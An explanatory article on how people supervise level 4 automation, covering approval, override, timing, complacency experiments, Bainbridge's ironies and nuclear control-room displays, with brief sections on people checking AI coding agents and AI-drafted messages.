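# Human supervision of level 4 automation: alerts, approval, override and review

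## What level 4 means and what the human still does

Level 4 automation does all the routine work of a task by itself and involves a human only in exceptional situations. Examples include driverless taxis, metro trains with no staff on board, some functions in nuclear plants, and some AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer). The number comes from scales that engineers and regulators use to rank how much of a task a machine does. The scales differ in their details, and 4 is a low rank on one of the oldest.

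In all of these systems, people still respond to alerts, approve some actions, override others and review what the machine did. How much depends on them varies greatly, so for any such system one needs to know whether safety depends on the human's response or only progress does. If a robotaxi that has pulled over waits ten minutes for advice, its passenger will be late, but a chemical plant that waits ten minutes for somebody to close a valve may poison its neighbours.

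### Supervisory control

Engineers call the general arrangement supervisory control. A human sets goals and limits and sometimes steps in, while a machine handles the moment-to-moment control. Some early work concerned remotely operated robot arms. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people and computers could share control of undersea vehicles that search for and recover objects. In *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, Brooks and Sheridan built a computer-controlled manipulator that performed the well-defined subtasks under the operator's supervision, while the operator handled the unpredictable parts of the task.

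Fleming, Nyre-Yu and Luxat (2020), in *Human Factors Considerations for Automating Microreactors*, apply the term to human involvement ranging from monitoring, through occasional programming, to active control. Level 4 is towards the monitoring end, although the human still does more than watch.

### A day at an automated waterworks

In a hypothetical example, a waterworks cleans river water and pumps 600 cubic metres an hour to a town. Its one supervisor also looks after several other sites. She is responsible for answering alerts and for approving, overriding and reviewing the automation's actions. Real workplaces use other titles for this role, such as operator, dispatcher or user.

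Overnight, the control system sets the dose of coagulant, the chemical that makes dirt clump together. It also rinses filters as they clog and starts and stops pumps, all without human approval. The system may work alone as long as it stays inside its operating domain, which is the set of conditions that its designers built it to handle without a human and in which its owner lets it do so. Here, the river's cloudiness must stay below a set limit and the instrument readings must agree.

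At seven the supervisor reads a status report, which is a display or summary of what the system has done, is doing and is scheduled to do. It requires no immediate action. This morning's report shows normal output, two filters rinsed and a third due for rinsing at half past four.

At 10:20 an alert sounds because the water leaving filter 2 seems too cloudy. An alert is a message the machine sends to get a human's attention, and in industrial plants it is usually called an alarm. She checks a second instrument, finds the water clear and concludes that an air bubble has passed the sensor. The alert was a false alarm, meaning that there was no real problem. The opposite error is a miss, a real problem that triggers no alert. Misses are harder for her to learn about, since nothing prompts her to look.

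Just after noon, a camera at the river intake picks up a sheen on the water. The software cannot tell whether it is oil or pollen, so it sends the supervisor the picture and asks her. She replies that it is pollen. An alert like this, which asks the supervisor a question or requests advice, is called a help request.

Then rain upstream muddies the river, and the cloudiness approaches the limit of the operating domain. The system proposes to switch from the river to a borehole. The licence allows only a few days of borehole pumping a year, so the owner has reserved that step for a human. The system therefore needs her approval, the consent it must have before it carries out a proposed action. She gives it at 14:05. If she had been away from her desk, the cloudiness would have crossed the limit and the system would have closed the intake, leaving the town to draw on a hilltop reservoir. A closed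 intake is this plant's safe fallback, the state the system reaches by itself when it cannot continue.

Shortly before 4:30 she remembers that a maintenance crew is standing in filter 3, so she blocks the rinse. This is an override, a human act that blocks, reverses, replaces or stops what the system decided.

On Friday she carries out the periodic review, in which she examines completed automated decisions, in full or by sample, to correct the system or its limits. She checks every override and a sample of fifty dosing decisions from several hundred. She finds a miss in the sample, where the dose rose an hour late on two mornings and no alert sounded. She also orders a new sensor for filter 2.

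All this assumes that she keeps checking properly. After two years of accurate status reports, she may begin to skim them. Complacency means checking automation less than its real failure rate warrants because it has usually worked, so light checking of a machine that very rarely fails is not complacency.

### What a 4 stands for on five scales

The waterworks would be level 4 on some scales and a different level on others. In *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines*, O'Hara and Fleger (2020) give the scale that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses for power plants, which runs from 1 (manual operation) to 5 (autonomous operation). Level 4 is called "operation by exception". At this level, the automation is essentially autonomous until specific situations arise, and in the NRC's wording, operators "must approve of critical decisions and may intervene".

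SAE International, an engineering standards body, ranks driving automation from 0 to 5 in its standard J3016, currently titled *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026). Its short descriptor for level 4 is automated driving under defined conditions, "with human driving not needed to mitigate risk". SAE notes that the short descriptors are not the definitions, which appear in later sections. The level applies to the feature engaged at the time, so the same car can operate at level 2 on one road and level 4 on the next.

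Grade 4, the highest grade of automation on urban railways, is unattended train operation. The system drives the train and operates the doors with no staff on board, while people in a control centre monitor the line.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) names five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. At level 4, the user is an approver. The agent involves the user only when it meets a blocker it cannot resolve, such as a failure that halts the work, a missing password or a consequential action that needs sign-off. The paper allows the user to be another AI agent, so approval on this scale need not come from a person.

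The fifth scale is Sheridan and Verplank's ten-point scale. In the 2000 restatement that Fleming and colleagues reproduce, a computer at level 4 only "suggests one alternative". The arrangements that other scales call level 4 start higher on this scale. At level 5 the computer executes its suggestion if the human approves, at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto, and at level 7 it acts and then always informs the human.

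| Scale | Meaning of 4 | What the human still does | If no answer comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC, nuclear plants (1 to 5) | Operation by exception | Approves critical decisions; may intervene | The critical action waits; the level includes no safe fallback |
| SAE J3016, road vehicles (0 to 5) | Automated driving under defined conditions | Need not drive or serve as the backup; may give advice | The vehicle reaches a safe fallback by itself |
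| Grades of automation, urban trains (4 is the highest) | Unattended train operation | Watches the line from a control centre | Depends on the design of the line |
| Feng and colleagues, AI agents (1 to 5) | User as an approver | Clears blockers, supplies credentials, signs off consequential actions | The agent waits or works around the blocker |
| Sheridan and Verplank, general (1 to 10) | The computer suggests one alternative | Decides and acts | Nothing happens |

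The five scales measure different things. SAE's levels depend largely on who drives and who is the backup, the railway grades on what staff a train needs, and the scale for AI agents on how the user takes part. Sheridan and Verplank ranked the computer's authority relative to the human's along a single line. *A Levels-of-Automation Framework for Computerized Procedure Systems in Small Modular Reactors* (Choi and Kim, 2026) points out that a single line leaves out cases where a machine can do almost all the analysis while a person still carries out every action by hand. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens addressed this in 2000 by rating four stages separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The waterworks would score high on all four for its coagulant dose, but for the borehole it would score high on the first two and only 5 on choosing an action.

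### How "exception" changed its meaning

The nuclear scale came from aviation. In a 1991 report for NASA, Charles Billings described a range of ways for pilots to manage an automated aircraft, including management by consent and management by exception. Under management by consent, the automation pursues the goals the pilots set, but it needs their consent before each new phase of flight or before certain critical procedures. The one example Billings knew of in service was the Airbus A320, which would not start a programmed descent from cruising altitude until a pilot enabled it. Under management by exception, the automation can perform every action the flight requires, and does so "unless the pilot takes exception".

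Billings saw an advantage in consent because it keeps pilots aware of what the aircraft is about to do and lets them object. But he noted that the consent had to be informed, and that designers did not yet know how to keep it from becoming perfunctory.

Nearly two decades later, in *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems*, O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues (2010) chose a modified version of Billings's scheme to suit the varied automation of nuclear plants. In one large change, they replaced Billings's exception, the pilot's objection, with an unusual situation in the plant. When one arises, the operators must approve the critical decisions.

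The NRC illustrates the nuclear meaning with a reactor start-up, which runs as a series of sequences. Under operation by consent, the automation completes one sequence and stops so that an operator can check the result and authorise the next. Under operation by exception, the automation checks its own result and continues to the next sequence, and it stops and notifies the operator only if it encounters something unexpected.

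Billings's meaning has since returned to the nuclear literature. In the scale that Choi and Kim propose for computerised operating procedures, "exception" means that the system announces an action and executes it unless the operator rejects it within a set time. They treat this as roughly equivalent to the NRC's level 4. But if the supervisor is out of the room, a critical action waits for approval under the NRC's wording and goes ahead under Choi and Kim's. Anyone who reads that a system operates "by exception" therefore has to find out whether it acts or waits when the supervisor doesn't respond.

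### Who brings the system to safety

SAE's level 4 differs most from the nuclear level 4 in what happens when the human does nothing. SAE calls the safe fallback a minimal risk condition. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) repeats SAE's definition of this as a condition to which a user or the driving system may bring the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not be completed. A familiar example is a car stopped on the hard shoulder.

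A system may be able to drive without being able to reach a minimal risk condition on its own. Connected Automated Driving's *Dynamic driving task fallback* explains that a level 3 system can do all the driving within its domain and still be unable to perform the fallback in every situation. It then asks the user to intervene, and safety depends on whether the user does. A level 4 system does not depend on the user in this way. Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation* reproduces a table of roles from an older edition of the standard, in which a level 4 user may take over after a request but does not have to, and does not have to decide whether or how to reach a minimal risk condition. If the user does not respond, the system reaches that condition itself.

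Six carmakers, including Ford, Toyota and Volkswagen, worked out safety principles for each level of automation. Tellis's *Automated Vehicle Research (AVR) Project Deliverables* lists events that a level 4 car must be able to handle. These include a failure that prevents the car from doing the whole driving task, and an operator who does not respond properly when the car is about to leave its operating domain. SAE drew on this project for an earlier edition of its standard, *J3016* (2021).

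A human can still help a level 4 car through "remote assistance", a term introduced in the 2021 edition of SAE's levels. Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *SAE updates its levels of driving automation* explains it as information or advice from a distance that helps a driverless vehicle proceed when it cannot handle a situation on its own. By SAE's definition, the car must be able to reach safety without this advice, although it may stop in a bad place. National law can give the human further duties, as German law does.

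The nuclear level 4 requires human approval for critical decisions but does not specify what happens to the plant while approval is missing. Other equipment may still protect the plant. O'Hara and colleagues give the example of the scram, the rapid shutdown of a reactor, which automation can initiate when personnel have failed to do so. Some proposed microreactors go further and rely on passive safety, in which physical laws and material properties keep the reactor in a safe state. Fleming and colleagues write that human tasks in such a design may serve only as a secondary check. An SAE level 4 rating therefore establishes whether safety requires a human response, while for a nuclear function at level 4 this depends on the rest of the plant.

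### Four kinds of override

The right to override sounds like a single power, but it takes four forms that need different things from the design.

A veto stops an action before it happens, as when the supervisor blocked the rinsing of filter 3. It works only if the system announces the action early enough and someone is paying attention between the announcement and the action. Level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale gives the human a limited time to veto.

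A reversal undoes an action that the system has already taken. At level 7, the computer acts first and informs the human afterwards, so the human cannot veto the action and must rely on reversal or one of the stronger forms. Not every action can be reversed, since a supervisor can reopen a valve that the system has closed but cannot recover water that people have drunk.

In a takeover, the human does the work in place of the machine. O'Hara and colleagues say that personnel should generally be able to take manual control of all or part of a system, and that they need to keep up the skills to do so. Not every design allows this. On the scale for AI agents, a user at level 2 can take control of the agent's work at any time, but Feng and colleagues note that at level 3 there may be no way to do this, and the user has to send messages and request changes.

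A full stop ends all activity. At level 5 of the same scale, Feng and colleagues leave the user only this control, in the form of an emergency off-switch. It takes little skill to use, but it helps only if the stopped state is safe. An aircraft in mid-air has no safe stopped state, and a car at speed has none until it reaches a place to pull in. The principles that Tellis presents therefore require a level 4 car to deny a request to stop the automation if stopping it would put the vehicle in a hazardous state.

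That rule limits the human's authority for safety, and engineers disagree about how far such limits should go. Billings compared two airliners in his NASA report. The A320's flight control system kept the pilot from exceeding certain angles of bank and pitch, unless the pilot switched off parts of the flight control computers or flew below their cutoff values. The MD-11 also had protective limits, but its pilots could override them by pushing harder on the controls. A hard limit prevents a pilot's mistake, but it also prevents the violent manoeuvre that might, very rarely, avoid a collision. Billings observed that it puts the designer in ultimate command. He thought it was difficult to find evidence for either approach because such emergencies are so rare.

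### The time condition

Every kind of override, and every approval or answer that is meant to prevent harm, also has to arrive in time. The supervisor must notice the problem, decide what to do and act, and together these must take less time than the harm takes to occur:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until harm

All the times run from the start of the fault, so the time to notice it includes the delay before the instruments register anything. The time to act runs until the action has taken effect. The figures should describe a tired supervisor with another alert on the screen, since an average would understate about half of all response times. Where people cannot reliably meet the limit, the machine should take the action. O'Hara and colleagues give this as a reason why designers automate some actions in nuclear plants.

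The waterworks passes the test in one case. At 02:40 leaves clog the intake screen and the river pumps stop. The hilltop reservoir holds 3,600 cubic metres above the reserve for fire-fighting, and the town uses 600 an hour, so this water will last six hours. Suppose the supervisor needs ten minutes to notice the alert and twenty to decide, and a technician needs two hours to drive out, clear the screen and restart the pumps. That takes two and a half hours in total, and even an hour's delay at another site would leave time to spare. Safety still depends on a human, since the technician must clear the screen before the town starts to use its fire reserve at 08:40, but there is enough time to respond. Reactor designers try to give operators even longer. Choi and Kim report that the passive cooling system of SMART, a South Korean design, removes heat after shutdown for 72 hours without any corrective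 action by operators.

A different fault fails the test because the supervisor can't respond in time. A chlorine pump on the outgoing main sticks at full power. The pipe between the pump and the first house holds 60 cubic metres, so at a flow of 600 cubic metres an hour, the overdosed water arrives in six minutes. The supervisor needs nine minutes: three to notice, including one for the chlorine sensor to respond, four to decide whether to believe the reading, and two to shut the outlet valve. By then, overdosed water has been reaching the first house for three minutes. A clearer display might halve the time to decide, but the total would still be seven minutes, which is too long.

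The remedy is to let the system close the valve itself. The sensor and the valve each take one minute, so about 20 cubic metres of overdosed water enters the pipe and stops well short of the first house. The homes along the main draw from the reservoir instead. The supervisor still has to find out why the pump stuck, have the pipe flushed and approve the restart, and she has nearly six hours to do so.

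## Laboratory experiments on people watching reliable automation

The waterworks supervisor needs time to notice a fault, time to decide and time to act. Working with a reliable machine can lengthen all three. People who rarely check the machine notice its failures late, people who have not followed the process take longer to work out what is wrong, and people who are out of practice handle the controls badly. Psychologists have good laboratory evidence for the first two effects. The third builds up over months or years, so it is hard to produce in a laboratory.

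### The complacency experiments of 1993

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments in which 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had already described the procedure in detail, with 24 participants aged 19 to 43.

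The participants did two tasks by hand: they used a joystick to keep a target in the centre of a window, and they pumped fuel between tanks to hold the two main tanks at a set level. A computer did the third task, watching four gauges for faults. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, at unpredictable moments, a gauge's pointer drifted from its normal position. When the computer caught the fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected it in four seconds. When the computer missed the fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the drift and press a key.

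For one group, the computer's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten minutes for half of the group, and 9 for the other half. For a second group, its reliability switched between these two levels every ten minutes. Both groups were left with the same average number of faults to catch, 4.5 every ten minutes.

The groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but in every later ten-minute block the group with changing reliability did better. After the fourth block, that group was catching more than 80% of the faults the computer missed, while the group with constant reliability stayed at a low rate. Within the constant group, the level of reliability made no significant difference. People whose computer missed seven faults in ten minutes were about as poor at catching them as people whose computer missed two.

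Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted the difference between the groups from a proposal by the psychologist Ellen Langer that people form a fixed view of a device when they first use it, and that each similar encounter strengthens this view. A computer that performs the same way in every block gives people no reason to revise their first impression, even if it performs badly. If its performance varies, they stay unsure of it and keep checking it.

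Some simpler explanations do not fit the results. Both groups had detected faults equally well when they did all three tasks by hand, and they responded equally fast. The group with changing reliability also did just as well with the joystick and the fuel, which suggests that the other group could have checked the gauges more without doing worse on those tasks. Failing to do so is complacency in the strict sense. The instructions may have added to it, however. Both groups were told to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel because the computer would watch the gauges, though they were also warned that the computer was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it. Many employers give supervisors of automated systems similar instructions.

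The computer caught no faults in the last 20 minutes. The group with constant reliability improved but did not reach the other group's level.

In the 1993 paper, Parasuraman and colleagues also tested people who had nothing to do except watch the gauges. They detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability changed. The effect therefore seems to occur only when people have other tasks to do at the same time. Most supervisors of level 4 systems do, since a main reason to automate routine work is to free people for other things.

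### Slower decisions after a failure

A person who notices a failure still has to understand it. Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice based on stored knowledge, and studied what people did after the program failed. People who had used the program then made decisions more slowly than people who had worked without it. Slower decisions were associated with low situation awareness, which means knowing what a system is doing, what that implies and what is likely to happen next.

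Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the lost awareness was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone checking a proposed route can just read it, without working through the information as they would to plan one. People who kept more control over the task lost less awareness.

Automation can also hide information that people need. Kaber and Endsley, in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, give the example of a Boeing 747 over the Pacific. Its autopilot compensated for a gradual engine failure, so the pilot was unaware of the failure until the autopilot could no longer do so. The jet fell thousands of feet before the crew regained control.

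### What 18 experiments found together

In a 2014 meta-analysis, Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments of this kind, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. Few of the experiments had reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked each experiment's conditions by degree of automation and by how people performed, then correlated the two rankings. A correlation of +1 means that the performance measure always rose with more automation, and −1 means that it always fell.

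| Measure | Experiments with data | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |

More automation tended to improve routine work and to worsen performance when people had to take over. The workload result was borderline because more automation increased workload in two of the 12 experiments and had no relation to it in four. The results for situation awareness were also mixed.

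The trade-off was much steeper in six experiments that compared automation that only gathers and analyses information with automation that also helps to choose or carry out the action, with a correlation of −0.90 with performance after a failure. This suggests that people keep a useful grasp of a process as long as they choose the actions themselves, and that supervisors of a level 4 system, which makes nearly all the choices, are likely to lose it.

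Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues (2015) later found the same trade-off in a simulated chemical plant. *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation* compared four arrangements: fully manual control, an intermediate level at which the computer proposed actions and the person chose among them, full automation, and an "adaptable" design that let people decide which of four tasks to hand over. Full automation gave the best results in normal running and the worst when something failed. Manual control was less efficient but more stable. The researchers had hoped that the adaptable design would combine the advantages of both. In normal running it came closer to full automation than the intermediate level did, but it was no better than the intermediate level for situation awareness or handling faults.

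Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict performance in a real workplace. They argue that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in essentially unpredictable ways, so researchers should study work in complex settings and draw design principles from what they observe. If that is right, engineers can treat the correlations as a warning about what can go wrong, but should not use them to calculate how badly a particular control room will perform.

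### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this trade-off should exist before most of the experiments took place. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) starts with a designer who regards human operators as unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operators are left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and they also have to monitor the machine and take over when it fails.

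Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. After monitoring for a long time, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. Something has usually gone wrong by the time a person takes over, so the job also requires more skill than normal.

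It also requires two kinds of knowledge. The first is general knowledge of how the plant behaves, which people gain by running it and seeing the results, and recall less easily when they seldom use it. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire. The second is knowledge of the plant's present state. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must step in suddenly has no such preparation and must decide with very little information.

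According to Bainbridge, vigilance studies had shown that even highly motivated people cannot effectively monitor a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Requiring operators to write down the readings does not solve this, since people can copy numbers without taking them in. An automatic alarm is therefore needed, but someone then has to notice if it stops working.

The experiments support parts of this argument. The 1993 results show that people miss failures of a machine they have come to take for granted, at least when they have other work. People who only watched the gauges did well, but their sessions lasted 30 minutes and had a fault every minute or less, so this result does not contradict the half-hour limit. The work on situation awareness supports the claim that people who have not been controlling a process make decisions slowly when they must take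 over. The meta-analysis fits the general pattern that the more the machine does, the worse people cope without it.

The claim about fading skill has the least support from these experiments. Most of the participants were students who had just learned the task, so they had no long-practised skill to lose. In the other experiment of their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues automated one of three tasks for ten minutes, then returned it to the participant, and repeated this cycle four times. They found no significant loss of performance when participants resumed manual control. This suggests that ten-minute breaks do little harm, but a supervisor may go for months without touching the controls.

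### People supervising AI

Recent experiments with AI systems have found similar lapses in people who check a machine's finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete Python programming tasks with an AI coding agent. Every participant worked under three conditions. The agent wrote correct code in one, and in the other two the experimenters had it produce either a defect that made the automatic checks fail or a "silent" defect that passed them. The researchers recorded where participants looked, what they clicked and bodily signals such as pulse.

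The participants readily recognised faulty code when the checks failed, but they often missed silent defects, and were often highly confident when they did. Some made only general checks that could not have revealed the defect, some never ran a test that would have exposed it, and some saw evidence of it but misread it. So a supervisor can appear busy and feel careful without examining the part where the fault lies. A company that measures oversight by counting clicks, or by asking people how closely they looked, would overestimate how thorough it is.

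A shortcut that experienced developers use also made the silent defects easy to miss. According to research reported in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), developers who oversee coding agents treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts save time and usually work, but nobody then looks for defects that the tests do not cover.

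Dissanayake and colleagues had first interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times when they had accepted its output without much checking. Some had done so deliberately because little was at stake, which is sensible delegation and not necessarily complacency. Others realised only afterwards that they had stopped paying attention. One said that discovering an AI had cited a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". Another felt that their coding skills were "getting rusty" because the AI wrote everything. This is weak evidence of skill loss, but it comes from ordinary work over a longer period than an experiment.

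Professional knowledge does not guarantee good checking either. Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients and asked physicians to review the messages. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), the physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the factual errors and about the same share of the omissions. Their approval would have let most of the errors through to patients unless a later check caught them. The physicians might have missed as many errors in a colleague's drafts, so these figures do not show that the AI made them careless.

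### Rehearsals, planted faults and manual work

Rehearsing failures is the most familiar remedy. Bainbridge recommended simulators, noting that even a primitive one can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that operators need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. Simulators can't reproduce faults nobody has anticipated, so training should cover general strategies for diagnosing problems. The most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training because their operators get the least practice at work.

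Rehearsal is likely to help people take over from automation more than it helps them notice failures. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found complacency in both novices and experts, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. But practice at the task differs from practice with failures. None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis trained participants with automation failures beforehand, so their results do not establish how much such training would help.

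A second remedy is to plant known faults in the work that people check and record whether they find them. Evidence for it comes from research on labelling, in which people search many items for a rare target. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people missed fewer targets as targets became more common, but they also raised more false alarms. When only 10% of the items contained a target, individuals in one of the experiments missed more than half of the targets. Combining several people's judgments reduced errors in almost all conditions, but it did not reduce misses in that one, because a majority vote will usually miss a target that each member usually misses.

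This seems to conflict with the 1993 experiment, in which people whose computer failed more often did not catch a larger share of the failures. But the tasks differed. People who label items look at every item and only have to judge it, while people in the flight simulation also had to decide when to look at the gauges. Planted faults may therefore work better for a reviewer with a stack of cases than for a supervisor who is busy with something else. For the supervisor, the 1993 results suggest planting faults irregularly, with several one day and then none for a week, so that the system never seems predictable.

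Planted faults also measure how well people check. Suppose the waterworks adds 20 false dosing records to the samples that the supervisor reviews over a month, and she finds 12 of them, a detection rate of 60%. If she also finds three real errors, there were probably about five in the records she examined. With only 20 planted records, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. The estimate also assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as real ones, which is difficult to arrange for faults that nobody has seen before.

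Bainbridge warned that if engineers artificially make the computer fail more often, its operators will stop trusting it. She cited an experiment in which people with a computer aid did worse than people without one, because they made all the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their work. The waterworks should therefore plant errors in copies of its records and leave the pumps alone. It also needs to tell the person checking them soon afterwards which errors were planted, so that she does not lower the dose to correct a mistake that never happened.

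The third remedy is regular manual work. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator where this is impractical. This maintains their skill and knowledge of the plant without relying on a drill to resemble the real task. The 1992 experiment suggests that brief, frequent switches do no harm in themselves. But the adaptable design that Le Blanc and colleagues tested, which let people choose what to do by hand, did not protect them when faults occurred. A fixed schedule may be necessary, although that experiment did not test one. Manual work also becomes less practical as one person supervises more machines, and some machines work too fast for anyone to do the same work by hand.

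### One emergency a year

Almost all of these experiments differ from professional supervision in who took part, how long they worked and how often things failed. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis. Le Blanc and colleagues noted that the psychology undergraduates in their earlier experiment had little training and may not have known the process well enough to develop good situation awareness under any arrangement. Professionals know more about their plant and have procedures, colleagues and alarms to help them. They also have much more to lose if they miss a fault, whereas in the 1993 simulation a missed fault corrected itself after ten seconds.

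The frequency of faults differs even more. With the better of the two constant computers, participants had to catch a fault about every five minutes. A supervisor who works 1,800 hours a year and meets one emergency a year waits about 20,000 times as long. Parasuraman and colleagues thought that complacency could also be a problem with automation that is between 99% and 100% reliable, but they did not test this. Complacency may well be worse with such automation, because people have even less reason to look. But a professional who misses such a rare failure has not necessarily been complacent.

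A short experiment also cannot show what years of uneventful work do to a person's skill, or how someone reacts to a real emergency after expecting another quiet shift. Observing supervisors at work would be slow. If each had one emergency per year, researchers would have to follow 50 supervisors for a year to see about 50 emergencies, all of them different. Researchers can create emergencies sooner by putting professional operators in a realistic simulator, but operators expect something to go wrong there.

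## Operation by exception in nuclear control rooms

Nuclear power plants employ licensed operators who know their plant and practise emergencies in simulators, unlike the participants in most laboratory experiments. Some of the automation they supervise stops when something unexpected happens and waits for their decision, while some shuts the reactor down without operator input.

### A start-up that halts for a decision

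The NRC's example of operation by exception, an automated reactor start-up, is hypothetical. According to the NRC, some new reactors start up by consent, and designers could let the crew choose to run the same start-up by exception. The guidelines that O'Hara and Fleger compiled for the agency are detailed enough to work out how a start-up by exception would proceed.

For example, one automated sequence might fill a steam generator, a vessel in which heat from the reactor boils water to drive the turbine. Normally, the automation starts a pump, raises the water to a target range, checks the level and moves on to the next sequence, all without approval. If two level gauges disagree, the automation cannot verify the result, so it stops and notifies the operator.

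The operator needs to know why the start-up stopped, because the right decision depends on the reason. O'Hara and Fleger therefore recommend that the screen identify the exception, give the operator the information to evaluate it, and list the valid options and their implications. Here the operator could enter a reading from a third gauge that the automation cannot access, bypass the check and continue, or fill the steam generator by hand. Bypassing the check would mean continuing without knowing the water level for certain, so it is a critical decision that a level 4 system has to leave to a person. The operator reads the third gauge, finds that it agrees with one of the other two, and enters the value. The automation then resumes.

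If the operator prefers to take over, the controls for doing so should be in plain view, and the system should confirm when it has received the command and when it has finished acting on it. Anyone who takes over halfway also needs to know what has already happened. For computerised procedures, which display the steps of an operation and can carry some of them out, O'Hara and Fleger suggest printing a status sheet every minute. If the screens fail, the crew can use the latest sheet to continue with paper procedures.

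A crew can also take work back when nothing is wrong. In quiet periods, operators could lower the level of automation and do some tasks by hand to stay proficient, much as Bainbridge recommended. In some designs, the system would change the level automatically, for instance when it detects that an operator is overloaded. The operator may then not realise which tasks the automation is doing, so the system should announce the change early enough for the operator to block it. Higgins, O'Hara and Hughes (2020) concluded in *Safety Evaluations of Adaptive Automation* that the NRC's guidance was still insufficient for judging what should trigger such changes.

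Waiting for the operator's answer delays the start-up, but the reactor is in no danger as long as the designers chose a safe stopping point and the plant's protection systems are working.

### Shutdown without approval

The most familiar of those protection systems is the scram. The NRC lists it and emergency core cooling among the actions that are automated because operators cannot perform them reliably in the time available or to the required standard. These functions resemble level 5 on the NRC's scale, at which operators mainly act as a backup if the system fails. They cannot normally disable the system but may be able to start it manually. A plant can therefore run its start-up at level 4 with level 5 protection in place.

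Higgins and colleagues quote the NRC's criteria for designers dividing work in this way. Automation suits actions that people would have to perform very quickly, repeatedly or with great precision. People should keep functions that need human knowledge and judgement, and those they must stay involved in to understand what the plant is doing. A decision can meet both sets of criteria. For example, a crew might judge better than a machine whether a shutdown is necessary, but take too long. Automation is the better choice for a scram because a late shutdown may damage the reactor, whereas an unnecessary one loses some production.

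Operators still influence automatic shutdown through the settings they choose. On a boiling-water reactor, a mode switch determines which instruments can trigger a scram. In start-up mode, these include monitors that measure intermediate levels of reactor power. In run mode, the plant bypasses those monitors and relies on others designed for higher power. An operator who mistakes the mode may be wrong about which protection is active, so O'Hara and Fleger want the display to show the current mode very conspicuously. When a mode change could have significant consequences, the system should also alert the operators and require them to verify it.

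### What a status display has to show

The supervisor of a level 4 function spends most of the time looking at displays that require no action. In a 2010 paper, O'Hara and colleagues said these displays should show the automation's goals, status, progress, reasoning and difficulties, and who is responsible for what. The NRC turned this list into specific recommendations in the third revision of its guidelines. The table gives the main ones and the confusion each helps to prevent.

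| What the display shows | Example | Confusion it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The band in which the automation should keep a steam generator's water level | The operator sees the level but cannot tell that it is wrong |
| Progress | A trend graph that includes the target value | A slow process looks like a stuck one |
| Responsibility | A mark on the step at which a person must open a manual valve | The operator and the automation each wait for the other |
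| Inputs and their quality | The readings that the automation is using | A bad sensor looks like a fault in the plant |
| Difficulty | The reason for a halt and the options for resolving it | The operator restarts a process that had good reason to stop |
| Reliability in present conditions | A green, yellow or red code | The operator trusts the automation outside the conditions it can handle |

An operator should be able to see the automation's overall status at a glance and open more detailed screens when something looks odd. Putting the overview and all the detail on one screen would make the few items that matter hard to find.

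Faults that the automation compensates for are the hardest for a display to reveal. O'Hara and colleagues describe a leaking tank that automation keeps topping up. In an illustration with invented numbers, the plant draws 20 litres a minute from the tank, and the pump that refills it can deliver 50. When the tank begins to leak 10 litres a minute, the automation raises the refill flow to 30 and the level stays steady. An operator who sees only the level can't detect the leak until it exceeds 30 litres a minute and the level starts to fall. The operator must then find out quickly whether the tank or the automation has failed.

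A better display shows the level beside the flow the automation has ordered and the flow the pump is delivering. If the automation has ordered 50 litres a minute and the pump is delivering 50, yet the level is falling, water must be escaping. If the pump is delivering only 15, the pump has failed. If the automation has ordered only 20 while the level falls, the fault is in the automation or in the reading it is using. The display would also have revealed the leak at the start, when the flow rose from 20 to 30 for no apparent reason.

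An alarm should interrupt the operator when, for example, a backup pump does not start within a set time after receiving its start signal. A routine change in the automation's status needs only an unobtrusive message that the operator can read when convenient. O'Hara and Fleger would also keep the automation's questions to a minimum. Ranking messages by urgency matters most in a serious upset, when alarms can arrive faster than anyone can read them.

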